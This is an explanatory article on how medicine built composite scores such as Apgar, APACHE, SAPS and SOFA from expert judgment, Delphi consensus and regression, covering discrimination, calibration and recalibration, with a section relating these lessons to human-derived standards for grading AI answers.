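# How medicine built composite risk scores from clinician judgment, and what AI value benchmarks can learn from them

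## What a composite score is and where judgment enters it

A composite index is one number calculated from several measurements by a fixed rule, usually a weighted sum. Medicine has relied on such numbers for more than seventy years. Intensive care units use them to grade how ill patients are, diabetes clinics use them to summarise weeks of glucose readings, and health economists use them to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve its quality. For many well-known indices, people's judgments determined what went into the number and how much each part counted. Those judgments were points agreed by a panel, clinicians' rankings of patients, or the public's choices between a longer life and a healthier one. People who evaluate AI systems have recently begun similar work because they too need to turn human judgments into a standard they can apply thousands of times.

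### The Apgar score

The score that hospital staff give newborns is small enough to take apart completely. The American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar (1953), in *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant*, wanted to compare the effects of different anaesthetics and delivery methods on babies. Doctors at the time measured the minutes to the first breath or the first cry, or called an infant mildly, moderately or severely depressed. Apgar objected that some infants breathe once and then stop, that others never cry properly, and that the three adjectives left too much to the observer. She listed every objective sign that bore on a newborn's condition and kept five that staff could judge easily without getting in the way of care. Each sign earns zero, one or two points, and the total runs from 0 to 10. Jackson (2025), in *The Apgar score and race*, gives the present-day version:

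| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Absent | Under 100 beats a minute | Over 100 |
| Breathing | Absent | Weak, irregular or slow | Strong, crying |
| Response to stimulation | None | Grimace | Cry |
| Muscle tone | None | Some flexion of arms and legs | Active flexion |
| Colour | Blue or pale all over | Body flesh-toned, limbs blue | Flesh-toned all over |

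Judgment enters first with the choice of components. Apgar called colour "by far the most unsatisfactory sign". Foreign material on the skin hid it, skin pigment complicated it, and many healthy babies kept blue hands and feet for several minutes. After comparing scores with deaths, she concluded that colour at one minute was relatively unimportant, but she kept it in the score. Jackson's explanation is that poor colour is a sign that heart rate and breathing had been poor a little earlier, and that one noisy item hardly mattered when Apgar compared broad groups of infants. Most American teaching material still describes a healthy newborn as "pink", which poorly describes many healthy Black babies, and Jackson's table replaces the word.

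Cut-offs must be chosen separately. Heart rates of 60 and 99 both earn one point, while 101 earns two. Three of Apgar's infants had rates above 140, probably because their mothers had received too much of a drug that raises blood pressure. She was puzzled about how to rate them and gave them full points. The total score needs cut-offs too. Apgar called a 7 at one minute "fair", while current guidelines treat a 7 at five minutes as reassuring.

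Someone then has to look at the baby and assign the points. *Adherence to the neonatal resuscitation algorithm for preterm infants* reports that staff at deliveries in a Spanish hospital commonly gave higher scores than reviewers who watched the video afterwards, particularly when the infant had needed help. Earlier work it cites found a median gap of two points on the ten-point scale.

The final step is to set the weights. Apgar found heart rate to be the most important of the five signs for diagnosis and prognosis, but gave it the same two points as colour. *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room*, which describes a trial of a modified Apgar score, attributes this to convenience at the bedside. Choosing equal weights is still a decision to treat a step on one sign as worth exactly as much as a step on any other.

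### What a weighted sum commits its users to

Most composite indices have the additive form

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the value of a component and each w is its weight, meaning how much the index changes when that component changes by one unit. In the Apgar score every x is 0, 1 or 2 and every w is 1.

In this formula, if component j gets worse by one unit, S falls by wⱼ, and another component r has to improve by wⱼ/wᵣ units to restore S. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, a European Commission paper on rankings of countries, show that this ratio does not depend on the current levels of j, r or any other component in the sum. A large enough gain on one component can therefore make up for any loss on another.

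A newborn loses one point on the Apgar score if its heart rate drops from slow to absent, and also loses one point if its hands and feet stay blue, though nobody believes these are equally bad. The score still works because its components usually move together. A baby without a heartbeat does not breathe well or cry either, so the total is very low anyway. An additive index can therefore work well on common cases and still give absurd results for unusual combinations, which matters when somebody tests it on invented cases.

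Adding up the components is legitimate under a condition called mutual preferential independence. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, defines this to mean that the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. It also gives a practical way to notice a violation. If people supplying the weights hesitate and answer "it depends" because of another component, the additive form is probably wrong for them. Analysts can redefine the components, or set a minimum for each one and screen out cases below it before adding.

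Weights are also easy to misread as statements of importance. Munda and Nardo use the example of an index in which one percentage point of protected species offsets €100 million of national income. If income is measured per head instead, the same trade might become one percentage point against €100. The ratio of the two weights then falls from 100 million to 100, although people value species and money the same as before. Interpreting a weight therefore requires knowing the unit and range of the thing it multiplies. For the same reason, the Government Analysis Function rejects asking people how important each criterion is in general. People will give safety a huge weight because it sounds important, even if the options differ very little in safety. The guide recommends asking how important the swing from the worst level to the best one is.

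Munda and Nardo are stricter still. They accept only weights derived from judgments that two cases are equal. Suppose a clinician considers two patients equally ill, although the first is two units worse on component A and the second is six units worse on component B. Then 2w_A = 6w_B, so A has three times the weight of B. With n components, n − 1 such judgments determine all the weights, provided the weights must sum to one. Munda and Nardo admit that this is much harder than collecting importance ratings, and they suspect that this is why most people collect ratings instead.

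### Three targets

Whether a set of weights is any good depends on what the index is supposed to hit.

Some composite scores predict an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as death, so they can be checked against what happens. Such a score is wrong if people it rates as low-risk die more often than people it rates as high-risk, or if the risks it assigns them are inaccurate. Its weights don't have to match anyone's sense of what matters.

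An index may instead be meant to reproduce experts' judgments. The Glycemia Risk Index, for example, is a score of glucose control that its developers fitted to clinicians' rankings of patients' glucose records. The error in such an index is the difference between its score and the judgment the experts would have given. If the experts overrate a danger, an index that overrates it equally is still accurate by this standard, and a patient's death after a good score does not show that the index failed. When experts disagree, no single formula can match them all.

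The third target is preference. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, multiplies each year of life by the value of the person's state of health, and that value comes from what people say they would trade for better health. Such an index is wrong when it ranks one prospect above another but the people whose preferences it should express would choose the other. Death rates can't show whether the ranking is right, and the ranking depends heavily on whom the researchers asked.

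People often use an index to measure something other than its original target without saying so. Apgar used her score to compare groups. Among babies delivered by caesarean section, the average was 8.0 after spinal anaesthesia and 5.0 after general anaesthesia. Jackson recounts that by the 1960s researchers were treating the score as a measure of each baby's risk of death, and that later researchers used low scores to explain an individual's learning problems or even criminal behaviour. *Assessing newborn scoring with each resuscitation (ANSWER)* (Rozycki, Foglia and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 500 papers from 2018 and 2019. About a third of the papers used the score to study problems and treatments in pregnancy, 30% to study the mode of delivery and anaesthesia, and 19% as a risk factor for later trouble. Only 16% used it simply to describe the newborn's condition.

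Rozycki and colleagues want to replace the score with one whose components are chosen using data. Their protocol calls for videos of at least 35 normal and 35 abnormal births, and a statistical search through several hundred candidate components for those that best distinguish the two groups. This removes much of the judgment from choosing components, but defining "normal" still requires some. A birth counts as normal if, among other things, the heart rate stayed above 100 and nobody had to intervene. Heart rate and interventions are also candidates, so either could distinguish the groups well partly because it helped define them.

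### Discrimination and calibration

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of success for a predictive index, and reporting guidelines such as *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* call for both.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who have an outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which *Perioperative risk scores* defines as the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event had a higher predicted risk than one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

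For example, two patients who died might have had predicted risks of 80% and 40%, and two who survived 50% and 10%. There are four ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. In three of them, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk (the exception is 40% against 50%), so the c-statistic is 0.75.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

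For example, if a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of death and 30 die, the model is well calibrated for this group. If 15 die, it has overstated the risk by a factor of two.

A model can have discrimination or calibration without the other. Halving all four risks in the first example changes every probability but not their order, so the c-statistic is still 0.75. A model that assigns everyone the average risk is calibrated overall but cannot distinguish between patients.

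Apgar's data show good discrimination, but the figure is based on only twelve deaths. Nine of the 65 infants who scored 0 to 2 died, as did two of the 182 who scored 3 to 7 and one of the 772 who scored 8 to 10. If tied pairs count as half, these three groups give a c-statistic of about 0.90. Another 13 newborns who died in the same months had no score. Calibration can't be assessed until someone assigns a risk to each score, because a score of 4 is not a probability. That risk will shift as care improves.

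A high c-statistic is also less informative about an individual baby than it seems. In national surveillance data from *Apgar score and neonatal mortality in China*, the death rate was 46.58 per 100 births for infants who scored 0 to 3 at both one and five minutes, and 0.05 per 100 for those who scored 7 to 10 both times. But more babies died in the second group, 3,318 compared with 2,292, because it included nearly 6.5 million babies. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists state in *The Apgar Score* (2015) that the score does not predict an individual infant's death or neurological outcome and that nobody should use it for that. Berry, in *Critical Care Scoring Systems*, is less critical of intensive care scores, describing them as moderately accurate at predicting one patient's survival and more valuable for comparing groups.

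Acting on a score can also make it look less accurate. In the 1960s researchers found that the five-minute score predicted death and disability better than the one-minute score, which made the earlier score seem unnecessary. Apgar replied, in Jackson's account, that this was what one should hope for. Staff help babies who score low at one minute, and that help prevents some of the deaths that would have made the score look accurate.

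### Reference value functions

People ask AI systems many questions that require a trade-off and have no answer key. Should a frail patient accept a dangerous operation for a chance of walking again? Is a thorough answer that frightens the reader better than a gentle one that leaves something out? An evaluator who wants to grade thousands of answers to such questions needs a standard. One candidate is a reference value function, a rule derived from human judgments that scores outcomes or answers and against which an AI system's judgments are compared. This is a new use of a composite index, and its target is usually the second or third of those described above.

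A list of criteria does not settle which of two answers is better when each is better on some criterion. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) deals with such pairs, where an evaluator who wants a winner has to declare a trade-off. The paper uses a data set in which people compared answers on four criteria. Equal weights of 0.25 would produce a winner in many pairs, but few evaluators can weigh criteria that precisely. A more cautious option in the paper lets the weights vary, as long as no criterion counts more than twice as much as another. An answer that is better on three criteria and worse on one then wins under any allowed weights (at worst by 0.6 to 0.4). If each answer is better on two, the winner depends on the weights, and the evaluator has to say more about them or leave the pair undecided.

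The constant rate of exchange is also a problem for AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tries to steer four such judges by changing the weights on attributes of an answer. For three of them, further training on the full set of human preferences worked better than changing the weights. The paper suggests that a single set of weights may not capture how people settle trade-offs, and proposes weights that vary with context. It also recommends that developers specify which attributes a judge should put first and how it should resolve conflicts between them, as well as which answers people preferred.

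A reference built from human judgments also depends on whose judgments were sampled. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) compares language models with a pattern of priorities derived from people who sorted a shared set of items. Leaving out any one participant barely changed the pattern, with average rank correlations to the original of 0.997, 0.981 and 0.950 for its three factors. This is good evidence that no single person drives the result, but it is not evidence that other people would have produced the same pattern. The paper limits its finding to the items, language and participants it used.

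## Points set by an expert panel: the APACHE scores in intensive care

In intensive care, researchers can directly test weights set by judgment by comparing the scores with which patients lived and died. The best-known example is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which a group at George Washington University began developing in 1978. Doctors could not tell from diagnoses alone how ill another doctor's patients were, and the group wanted a measure that hospitals could use to compare patients.

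*Comparing ICU Populations* (Zimmerman, Draper and Wagner, 2002) describes two ways researchers chose weights at the time. Some recorded measurements during treatment and weighted each one by how often particular values were followed by survival or death. APACHE's developers instead set the weights in advance, using earlier studies and expert opinion.

Two of those developers, Wagner and Draper (1984), report in *Acute physiology and chronic health evaluation (APACHE II) and Medicare reimbursement* that a group of experienced intensive care clinicians chose 34 physiological variables by consensus and decided how many points each abnormality earns. The points rise with distance from normal, but not in proportion to it. A patient who takes 12 to 24 breaths a minute gets no points, while a rate of 25 to 34 earns one, 35 to 49 earns three, and 50 or more earns four. Going from 34 breaths to 35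 adds more points than going from 24 to 34. Staff take the worst value of each variable in the first 24 hours and add up the points. They count unmeasured variables as normal, because doctors usually order the rarer tests only for patients with particular symptoms.

Knaus, Zimmerman and Wagner introduced APACHE in 1981 with data on 805 admissions, in which the score was consistently related to deaths and to how much treatment patients later received. Its 34 variables were too many for routine use, but the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS), introduced in 1984, used only 14 and performed about as well. According to Moreno's thesis *Performance of the ICU* (1997), SAPS was based on 679 patients in eight French units, and a panel of experts chose its variables and weights.

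APACHE II, published in 1985, cut the list to 12 variables. The developers also used clinical judgment to choose these, favoring objective, reliable and frequently measured variables that covered the vital organs. They kept the original points with slight changes and added points for age and severe chronic disease. Wagner and Draper call the core of the new version "the systematic application of clinical judgement". They also report that it tracked hospital survival slightly better than the original, even without 22 of the panel's variables.

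### One patient, item by item

Suppose a 70-year-old arrives with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient has had no surgery and has no severe chronic disease. The chart in Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System* gives these points:

| Item | Worst value in 24 hours | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 39.5°C | 3 |
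| Mean arterial pressure | 60 mm Hg | 2 |
| Heart rate | 125 a minute | 2 |
| Breathing rate | 30 a minute | 1 |
| Creatinine (a marker of kidney function) | 2.5 mg/dL | 3 |
| Glasgow Coma Score (15 is fully conscious) | 13 | 2 |
| Six other measurements | Normal | 0 |
| Age | 70 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

On the chart, this patient's fever adds as many points as the kidney trouble, and being 70 adds more than either. The developers gave the variables different ranges. Most can add up to four points, but a deep coma adds 12, and creatinine can add eight if the kidneys have failed suddenly. The total runs from 0 to 71.

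### From points to a probability

A score of 18 does not yet say how likely the patient is to die. To get a probability, the developers used logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the coefficients that make predicted probabilities fit the recorded deaths as closely as possible. The APACHE II equation first calculates a number L:

L = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + d

Here d depends on the diagnosis, and patients who have just had emergency surgery get a further 0.603. The probability of death in hospital is then

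p = eᴸ / (1 + eᴸ)

CCMDB's coding list, *APACHE II DX categories*, gives d as 0.113 for sepsis. For the patient above, L is −3.517 + 2.628 + 0.113 = −0.776, so the predicted risk is 32%. With the same 18 points, the risk is 8% for a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis (d = −1.507) and 1.4% for one with a drug overdose (d = −3.353).

Clinicians chose the cut-offs and the points in this calculation. The −3.517, the 0.146 and the values of d were estimated from the 5,815 admissions to 13 hospitals in *APACHE II* (1985). The regression used only the total score, so each extra point multiplies the odds of death, p/(1 − p), by about 1.16, whatever the point was given for. The regression could therefore stretch or compress the whole scale, but it could not show whether the panel had given fever too many points and kidney failure too few.

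The effect on the probability itself varies, because the curve is S-shaped. Five more points would raise the sepsis patient's risk from 32% to 49%, but the overdose patient's only from 1.4% to 2.9%.

### Weights estimated from deaths

The developers of the Mortality Probability Model (MPM) used regression both to select the variables and to set their weights. They didn't need points, because the equation gives a probability directly. By the early 1990s the other two families had adopted the same approach. Castella, Artigas and colleagues (1995) explain in *A comparison of severity of illness scoring systems for intensive care unit patients* that APACHE III's developers used logistic regression to choose the ranges of each variable and the points for each range, which the panel had chosen for APACHE II.

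The samples also grew:

| Model | Year | Patients | Where | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE | 1981 | 805 | 2 hospitals | Panel |
| SAPS | 1984 | 679 | 8 units | Panel |
| APACHE II | 1985 | 5,815 | 13 hospitals | Panel, then regression on the total |
| MPM | 1988 | 2,783 | 1 unit | Regression |
| APACHE III | 1991 | 17,440 | 40 hospitals | Regression |
| SAPS II | 1993 | 13,152 | 137 units | Regression |
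| MPM II | 1993 | 19,124 | 140 units | Regression |
| APACHE IV | 2006 | 110,558 | 104 units | Regression |

The later studies improved on the earlier ones in more than size. *The APACHE III prognostic system* (1991) drew on 14 volunteer hospitals and 26 that the researchers picked at random to represent American intensive care. It also used more information, including 78 diagnostic categories and where the patient had been before intensive care. *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993) covered 12 countries, and its developers fitted the weights on 65% of the patients and tested them on the other 35%.

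People still made many of the decisions. Moreno writes that experts usually list the candidate variables, and clinical judgment helps to shorten the list. For APACHE III, the developers tested 34 chronic conditions and kept seven. Diabetes affects survival but failed the statistical test, probably because the physiological measurements already reflected it.

Experts also exclude some variables on principle. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that no variable should directly reflect the type or amount of treatment, even though sicker patients get more of it. Hospitals use these models to judge treatment, and a model that included treatment would count some of the deaths caused by bad treatment as expected. The experts also had to choose an outcome and decide which patients to exclude. Moreno cites a European study in which SAPS II's diagnostic exclusions removed 23.1% of patients overall, but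 anywhere from none to 62.2% in individual units.

### Old and new scores in other hospitals

Castella and colleagues compared old and new versions of the severity scores on patients admitted to 137 intensive care units during three months of 1991. The new versions generally ranked patients better. The c-statistic, also called the area under the curve, rose from 0.78 to 0.85 for SAPS and from 0.77 to 0.81 for the MPM version that uses admission data. It rose only from 0.82 to 0.83 for the MPM version that uses a full day's data.

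The variables and the patients had also changed, so these gains cannot be credited to statistical weights alone. The test also favoured SAPS II and MPM II, whose developers had fitted them to other patients from the same units in the same months. Fitting weights to deaths did not guarantee good calibration either. Among the older models, only APACHE II, with its panel-set points, fitted the test sample acceptably, while the older MPM, whose weights came from a single medical centre, did not. The scores from APACHE II and III were highly correlated (r² = 0.827), so the new weights and the other changes had mostly kept patients in the order that the panel's points gave them.

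The results for APACHE III were less favorable in a British test. Beck, Taylor and colleagues (1997), in *Prediction of outcome from intensive care*, applied APACHE II and APACHE III to 1,144 consecutive patients in one mixed medical and surgical unit. The area under the curve was 0.806 for APACHE II and 0.847 for APACHE III, so the newer score was better at separating patients who died from those who survived. But its probabilities were less accurate. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic groups patients by predicted risk and adds up the gaps between predicted and actual deaths, so a larger number means a worse fit. It was 98.6 for APACHE II and 129.8 for APACHE III.

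More patients died than either version predicted. For surgical patients, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 1.27 with APACHE II and 1.56 with APACHE III. The two versions were closer for medical patients, at 1.22 and 1.28.

Pappachan, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Comparison of outcome from intensive care admission after adjustment for case mix*, found the same pattern among 12,793 patients in 17 units in southwest England. APACHE III had an excellent area under the curve of 0.89, but its calibration was poor, and 23% more patients died than it predicted. In the studies that Zimmerman and colleagues collected, the area under the curve for APACHE III stayed between 0.82 and 0.90, while the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.90 in Cleveland to 1.67 in Brazil. The model could rank patients well almost everywhere, but the risk of death at a given score depended on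 the place.

The predictions also became less accurate with age. *Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) IV* (2006) tested seven- and 14-year-old versions of APACHE III on American patients from 2002 and 2003. Both versions still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they overestimated deaths, the older one by more. The APACHE IV model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.88 and good calibration. For 90% of its 116 diagnoses, actual deaths did not differ significantly from predictions.

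### Recalibration to a local population

When a model ranks patients well but its probabilities are off, a hospital can keep the ranking and correct the probabilities. The simplest method takes the original model's L for each local patient and fits a new equation to local deaths:

L(new) = a + b × L(old)

*Performance of the score systems Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation II* reports a = 0.4022 and b = 1.0177 for APACHE III in a single unit. These values raise an original risk of 20% to 27%, and one of 50% to 60%. For APACHE II, with a = 0.1926 and b = 1.0686, 20% rises only to 22%, so the older model needed less correction in that unit. As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot improve discrimination. Moreno concludes that poor calibration can be corrected but poor discrimination cannot.

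Sometimes changing *a* alone is enough to correct the predicted total. Researchers in Japan began with this change in *Development and validation of the predictive risk of death model*, because the APACHE III version in use ranked Japanese patients by risk very well but predicted too many deaths. Moreno prefers the more thorough option of re-estimating every coefficient, but this requires many more patients than one unit usually has.

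Recalibration usually helps. *Evaluation of simplified acute physiology score 3 performance*, a review of tests of SAPS 3, the successor to SAPS II, found that recalibration improved the model in every study that tried it, although most of those studies covered a single centre. SAPS 3 was the first of these models to use patients from different regions of the world, but it still needed local correction. Keegan, Gajic and Afessa (2011) suggest in *Severity of illness scoring systems in the intensive care unit* that models may need an upgrade about every four years.

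A model can predict the correct total number of deaths and still misjudge the risk for groups of patients, because its errors cancel out. Moreno imagines 1,000 patients, half with a 5% risk of death and half with a 15% risk, and a model that gives everyone 10%. It predicts 100 deaths and 100 people die, but its estimate is double the first group's risk and a third below the second's. Similarly, when researchers recalibrated SAPS II for 99 Italian units, the fit improved but some of the problems remained.

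### What fitting to deaths could not settle

Regression produced probabilities that anyone could check, and its weights no longer depended on a panel's judgment of how a fever compares with a failing kidney. But regression could not show why a hospital's deaths differed from the prediction. Pappachan and colleagues concluded that the excess deaths in England might reflect worse care than in the United States or an equation that did not fit British patients, and their data could not separate the two. Recalibrating to British deaths would have removed the excess whichever was the cause. A hospital that recalibrates on its own patients has the same problem, because it makes its own past results the standard.

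All these models predict death in hospital, so a hospital can improve its figures by discharging dying patients, and better weights could not fix this either. APACHE III predicted more deaths in Cleveland than occurred, and Zimmerman and colleagues list early discharge to nursing facilities among the possible reasons. Keegan and colleagues cite Californian researchers who recommended counting deaths within 30 days instead, wherever they happen.

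The data entered into the models could also be unreliable. Several studies found that staff had difficulty scoring consciousness in as many as 43% of patients, often because the patients were sedated. The models then assign no points for coma, so they underestimate the risk for sedated patients with a serious brain injury. Staff may also record more illness once the data are used to judge them. Moreno gives the example of New York State, which began evaluating its heart surgeons. Recorded congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% of patients in 1989 to 7.6% two years later.

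The panel's version, APACHE II, has outlasted many of these improvements. Berry still lists it among the most commonly used scores in intensive care, more than 40 years after its developers collected their data. This is partly because anyone could add up its points from a printed chart, whereas hospitals originally had to buy the APACHE III equations from a company. Intensive care also uses scores such as SOFA that describe how badly organs are failing. Their developers could not rely on deaths alone to decide what counts as failure.

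## Agreement in rounds: the Delphi method and the revision of the SOFA score

Experts have to agree on how many points a score should give for a failing liver, because no hospital record contains the right number. In medicine they often do this by the Delphi method. Members of a panel fill in a questionnaire anonymously, see how the group answered, and then answer again.

Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and their colleagues developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In an early study they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Over five questionnaires the estimates moved closer together, though nobody ever found out whether they were right.

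### How a Delphi study runs

Organisers first choose a panel, and their entry requirements differ a lot. For *International expert consensus on managing elective hernia repair in patients with Crohn's disease*, the investigators found about 30 candidates through professional networks. They invited the 24 who had published at least 30 papers on hernias, contributed to an international guideline or served on a hernia society's steering committee. *The complication sum score* (2026) describes a composite index for complications of oesophageal cancer treatment. Its panel was open to surgeons, oncologists, dietitians, physiotherapists and specialised nurses with at least a year in the field, and each could invite up to five more people. The panel consisted of professionals, although it rated how much each complication affects a patient.

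In the first questionnaire, panellists can give numbers or vote on statements. The oesophageal cancer panel gave each complication a weight from 0 to 100. In a Spanish project, *Multidisciplinary Delphi consensus on malignancy screening in patients with common variable immunodeficiency*, 20 specialists drafted statements about cancer screening, which a wider panel rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The drafters also voted on the statements they had written.

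The organisers then return the group's answers without names. Members of the oesophageal cancer panel saw the median weight for each complication and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. These numbers don't show why members chose their answers, so in *Delphi Consensus on Attenuated Androgen Use for Long-Term Prophylaxis in Hereditary Angioedema*, a Portuguese study, anyone who chose less than "strongly agree" had to write a comment.

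In the next round, panel members can change their ratings. The Portuguese experts re-rated only the statements that had failed. The Spanish organisers first reworded failed statements in response to comments. Rewording can clear up a misunderstanding, but the panel may then approve a weaker statement than the one it rejected.

Organisers also need a rule for stopping. The oesophageal cancer study was to end when the panel agreed on every complication or when answers no longer changed significantly between rounds. For *Development and Validation of the Chinese Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty Scale*, seven experts completed four rounds, and the fourth gave the same results as the third. Answers can stabilise without agreement, so a panel that splits 60 to 40 twice in a row has probably finished, with disagreement as its result.

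The distinction matters when the ratings become weights. Suppose two complications both have a median rating of 60, but the middle half of the ratings runs from 55 to 65 for the first and from 30 to 85 for the second. If the developers use the median, both complications get the same weight, and users of the index can't tell from the weights that the panel was divided over the second.

### Consensus at 70% and at 80%

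When a panel votes on statements, the organisers must decide how much agreement is enough. The Spanish project required 70% of the panel to agree or strongly agree. The *Vth Brazilian Consensus Conference on Helicobacter pylori Infection* required agreement from 80% of voters, and the Portuguese study required more than 85% to choose "strongly agree".

The rule can change what goes into a score. Suppose 20 experts are asked whether three measurements belong in a new index, and they answer on a five-point scale:

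| Measurement | Strongly agree | Agree | Undecided or against | Total agreement | 70% rule | 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 12 | 6 | 2 | 90% | In | In |
| Platelets | 6 | 9 | 5 | 75% | In | Out |
| Temperature | 5 | 8 | 7 | 65% | Out | Out |

The same ratings produce a two-component index under the 70% rule and a one-component index under the 80% rule. The Portuguese rule would produce no index, since only 60% strongly agree even about creatinine.

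Dropouts can have a similar effect. If two of the five people who did not support platelets skip the second round and everyone else votes as before, agreement rises from 15 out of 20 (75%) to 15 out of 18 (83%), and platelets pass the 80% rule.

Readers can only notice such things if the organisers report them, and many don't. *ACCORD guideline for reporting consensus-based methods in biomedical research and clinical practice* gives two examples of poor reporting: not clearly defining consensus and not explaining how the organisers chose the panel. The project led to a checklist, *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (2024), which covers Delphi studies and other consensus methods. Its developers used a Delphi study themselves and reported their dropouts. Of the 72 people they recruited, 58 completed the first round, 54 the second and 51 the third.

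### Accuracy and conformity

Even a well-reported Delphi study doesn't show whether the rounds improved the answers, so researchers test this by asking panels questions with known answers and comparing the final round with the average answer of similar people who answered only once. Gene Rowe and George Wright's review of such experiments, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), found that Delphi panels were more accurate than simple averages in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures, and they criticised the experiments for often using students and general-knowledge questions. Students answering such questions may respond to feedback quite differently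 from experienced surgeons.

Fred Woudenberg had reached a harsher verdict in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991). He found no evidence that the method was more accurate than others, and concluded that panels reach consensus mainly through pressure to conform. He attributed that pressure to the group statistic that the organisers send back. Someone who rated a complication 90 may move to 65 after learning that the median is 50. The move counts equally towards consensus whether they suspect they overlooked something or are tired of being the outlier.

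Defenders of Delphi can reply that conformity is worse in a meeting. In face-to-face methods everyone can see who holds which view, and a junior doctor may not want to contradict the head of department. Anonymity removes that pressure, though participants still feel pressure to move towards the median. Asking for written reasons, as the Portuguese study did, gives people something better than a number to respond to. Movement towards the median can also improve the result if those who know least move furthest. Organisers can help readers judge these effects by publishing the first-round ratings, which participants gave before seeing anyone else's.

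Many medical panels, however, have no known answer to check their judgments against. For them, the evidence on accuracy helps only indirectly, and conformity is dangerous mainly because it hides how much the experts disagree. The recent revision of SOFA is an unusually good case because the panel's proposals were tested against data from millions of patients.

### Six organs with four points each

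A consensus conference of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine developed the SOFA score in 1994, and Vincent, Moreno and Takala (1996) published it in *The SOFA (Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment) score to describe organ dysfunction/failure*. The S now stands for "sequential", because doctors also use the score for patients without sepsis and can repeat it every day. Doctors grade the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, brain and blood clotting from 0 to 4 each, then add the grades for a total of 0 to 24.

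According to *The SOFA score*, a history of the score's development and use, the designers wanted to describe complications over time, not to predict outcomes, though they accepted that any such score would also be associated with death. They left out the gut even though they believed it was the first organ affected in an infection. *Application Prospect of the SOFA Score and Related Modification Research Progress* explains that gut function seemed too complex and had no reliable, readily available marker.

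Because every organ has the same range of points, every organ has the same weight. A very low platelet count adds four points, and so does a deep coma. This would be a mistake if the aim were to predict death. In *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026) studied 29,820 admissions to four Swedish units. They found that each extra point for the brain on the first day was associated with 1.60 times the odds of dying within 30 days, the largest increase for any organ. The liver and clotting grades were the weakest predictors.

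SOFA can still describe organ failure well when its components differ in how strongly they are linked with death, since a liver can fail badly without killing the patient. These differences matter more when researchers use SOFA to judge a treatment. Pölkki, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality*, point out that this use requires the same grade to mean comparable severity in every organ. Otherwise, a drug that improves the platelet score by two points looks as good as one that improves the consciousness score by two points.

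The total still works better than its parts would suggest. *Non-linear and Interaction Analyses of Biomarkers for Organ Dysfunctions as Predictive Markers*, a nationwide study of sepsis, found that some organ grades predicted death poorly but that the risk of death rose steadily with the total. Failing organs damage each other, and treatment also links the grades. Doctors usually sedate and ventilate patients whose circulation is collapsing, which raises their brain and lung grades too. Equal weights work well enough in the Apgar score because its components are also linked.

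### The revision in eight stages

By the 2020s the SOFA table was out of date. Two points for circulation depended on drugs that doctors now rarely choose, and the score did not include dialysis. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large international group updated the score.

In stages 1 to 3, a panel of 60 intensive care experts used a modified Delphi process to define failure for each organ and propose measurements. In stage 4, systematic reviews supplied evidence on questions such as how drug doses relate to the risk of death. In stage 5, the panel agreed on a draft with eight organ systems, the original six plus the gut and the immune system.

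In stage 6, analysts tested the draft on 2.1 million admissions. They plotted the death rate against each measurement and used an algorithm to find the cut-offs that best separated patients who died from those who survived. These cut-offs broadly supported the panel's. In stage 7, the panel voted again after seeing the results. In stage 8, analysts tested the final version on another 1.2 million admissions. In all, the data covered 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 units in nine countries, and 8.1% of the patients died in intensive care.

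The group had also agreed that if the data conflicted with the experts' judgment, a committee would discuss it, with content validity "taking precedence over predictive validity". Content validity means that an item represents what the score is supposed to measure. The group could therefore use the data to move a cut-off, but the design did not allow it to give the brain more points than the liver. This differs from APACHE III, whose developers used data on patient deaths to set the points.

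These are the requirements for four points in the two versions. *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, an earlier article on whether the score needed an update, reproduces the original table.

| System | Four points in 1996 | Four points in SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs (blood oxygen relative to oxygen supplied) | 100 or less, with breathing support | 75 or less, with advanced breathing support, or a machine that oxygenates the blood |
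| Circulation | Noradrenaline or adrenaline above 0.1 µg/kg/min, or dopamine above 15 | Noradrenaline plus adrenaline above 0.4, a medium dose plus another such drug, or a mechanical pump |
| Liver (bilirubin) | Above 12 mg/dL | Above 12 mg/dL |
| Kidneys | Creatinine above 5 mg/dL, or very low urine output | Dialysis, or meeting the criteria for it |
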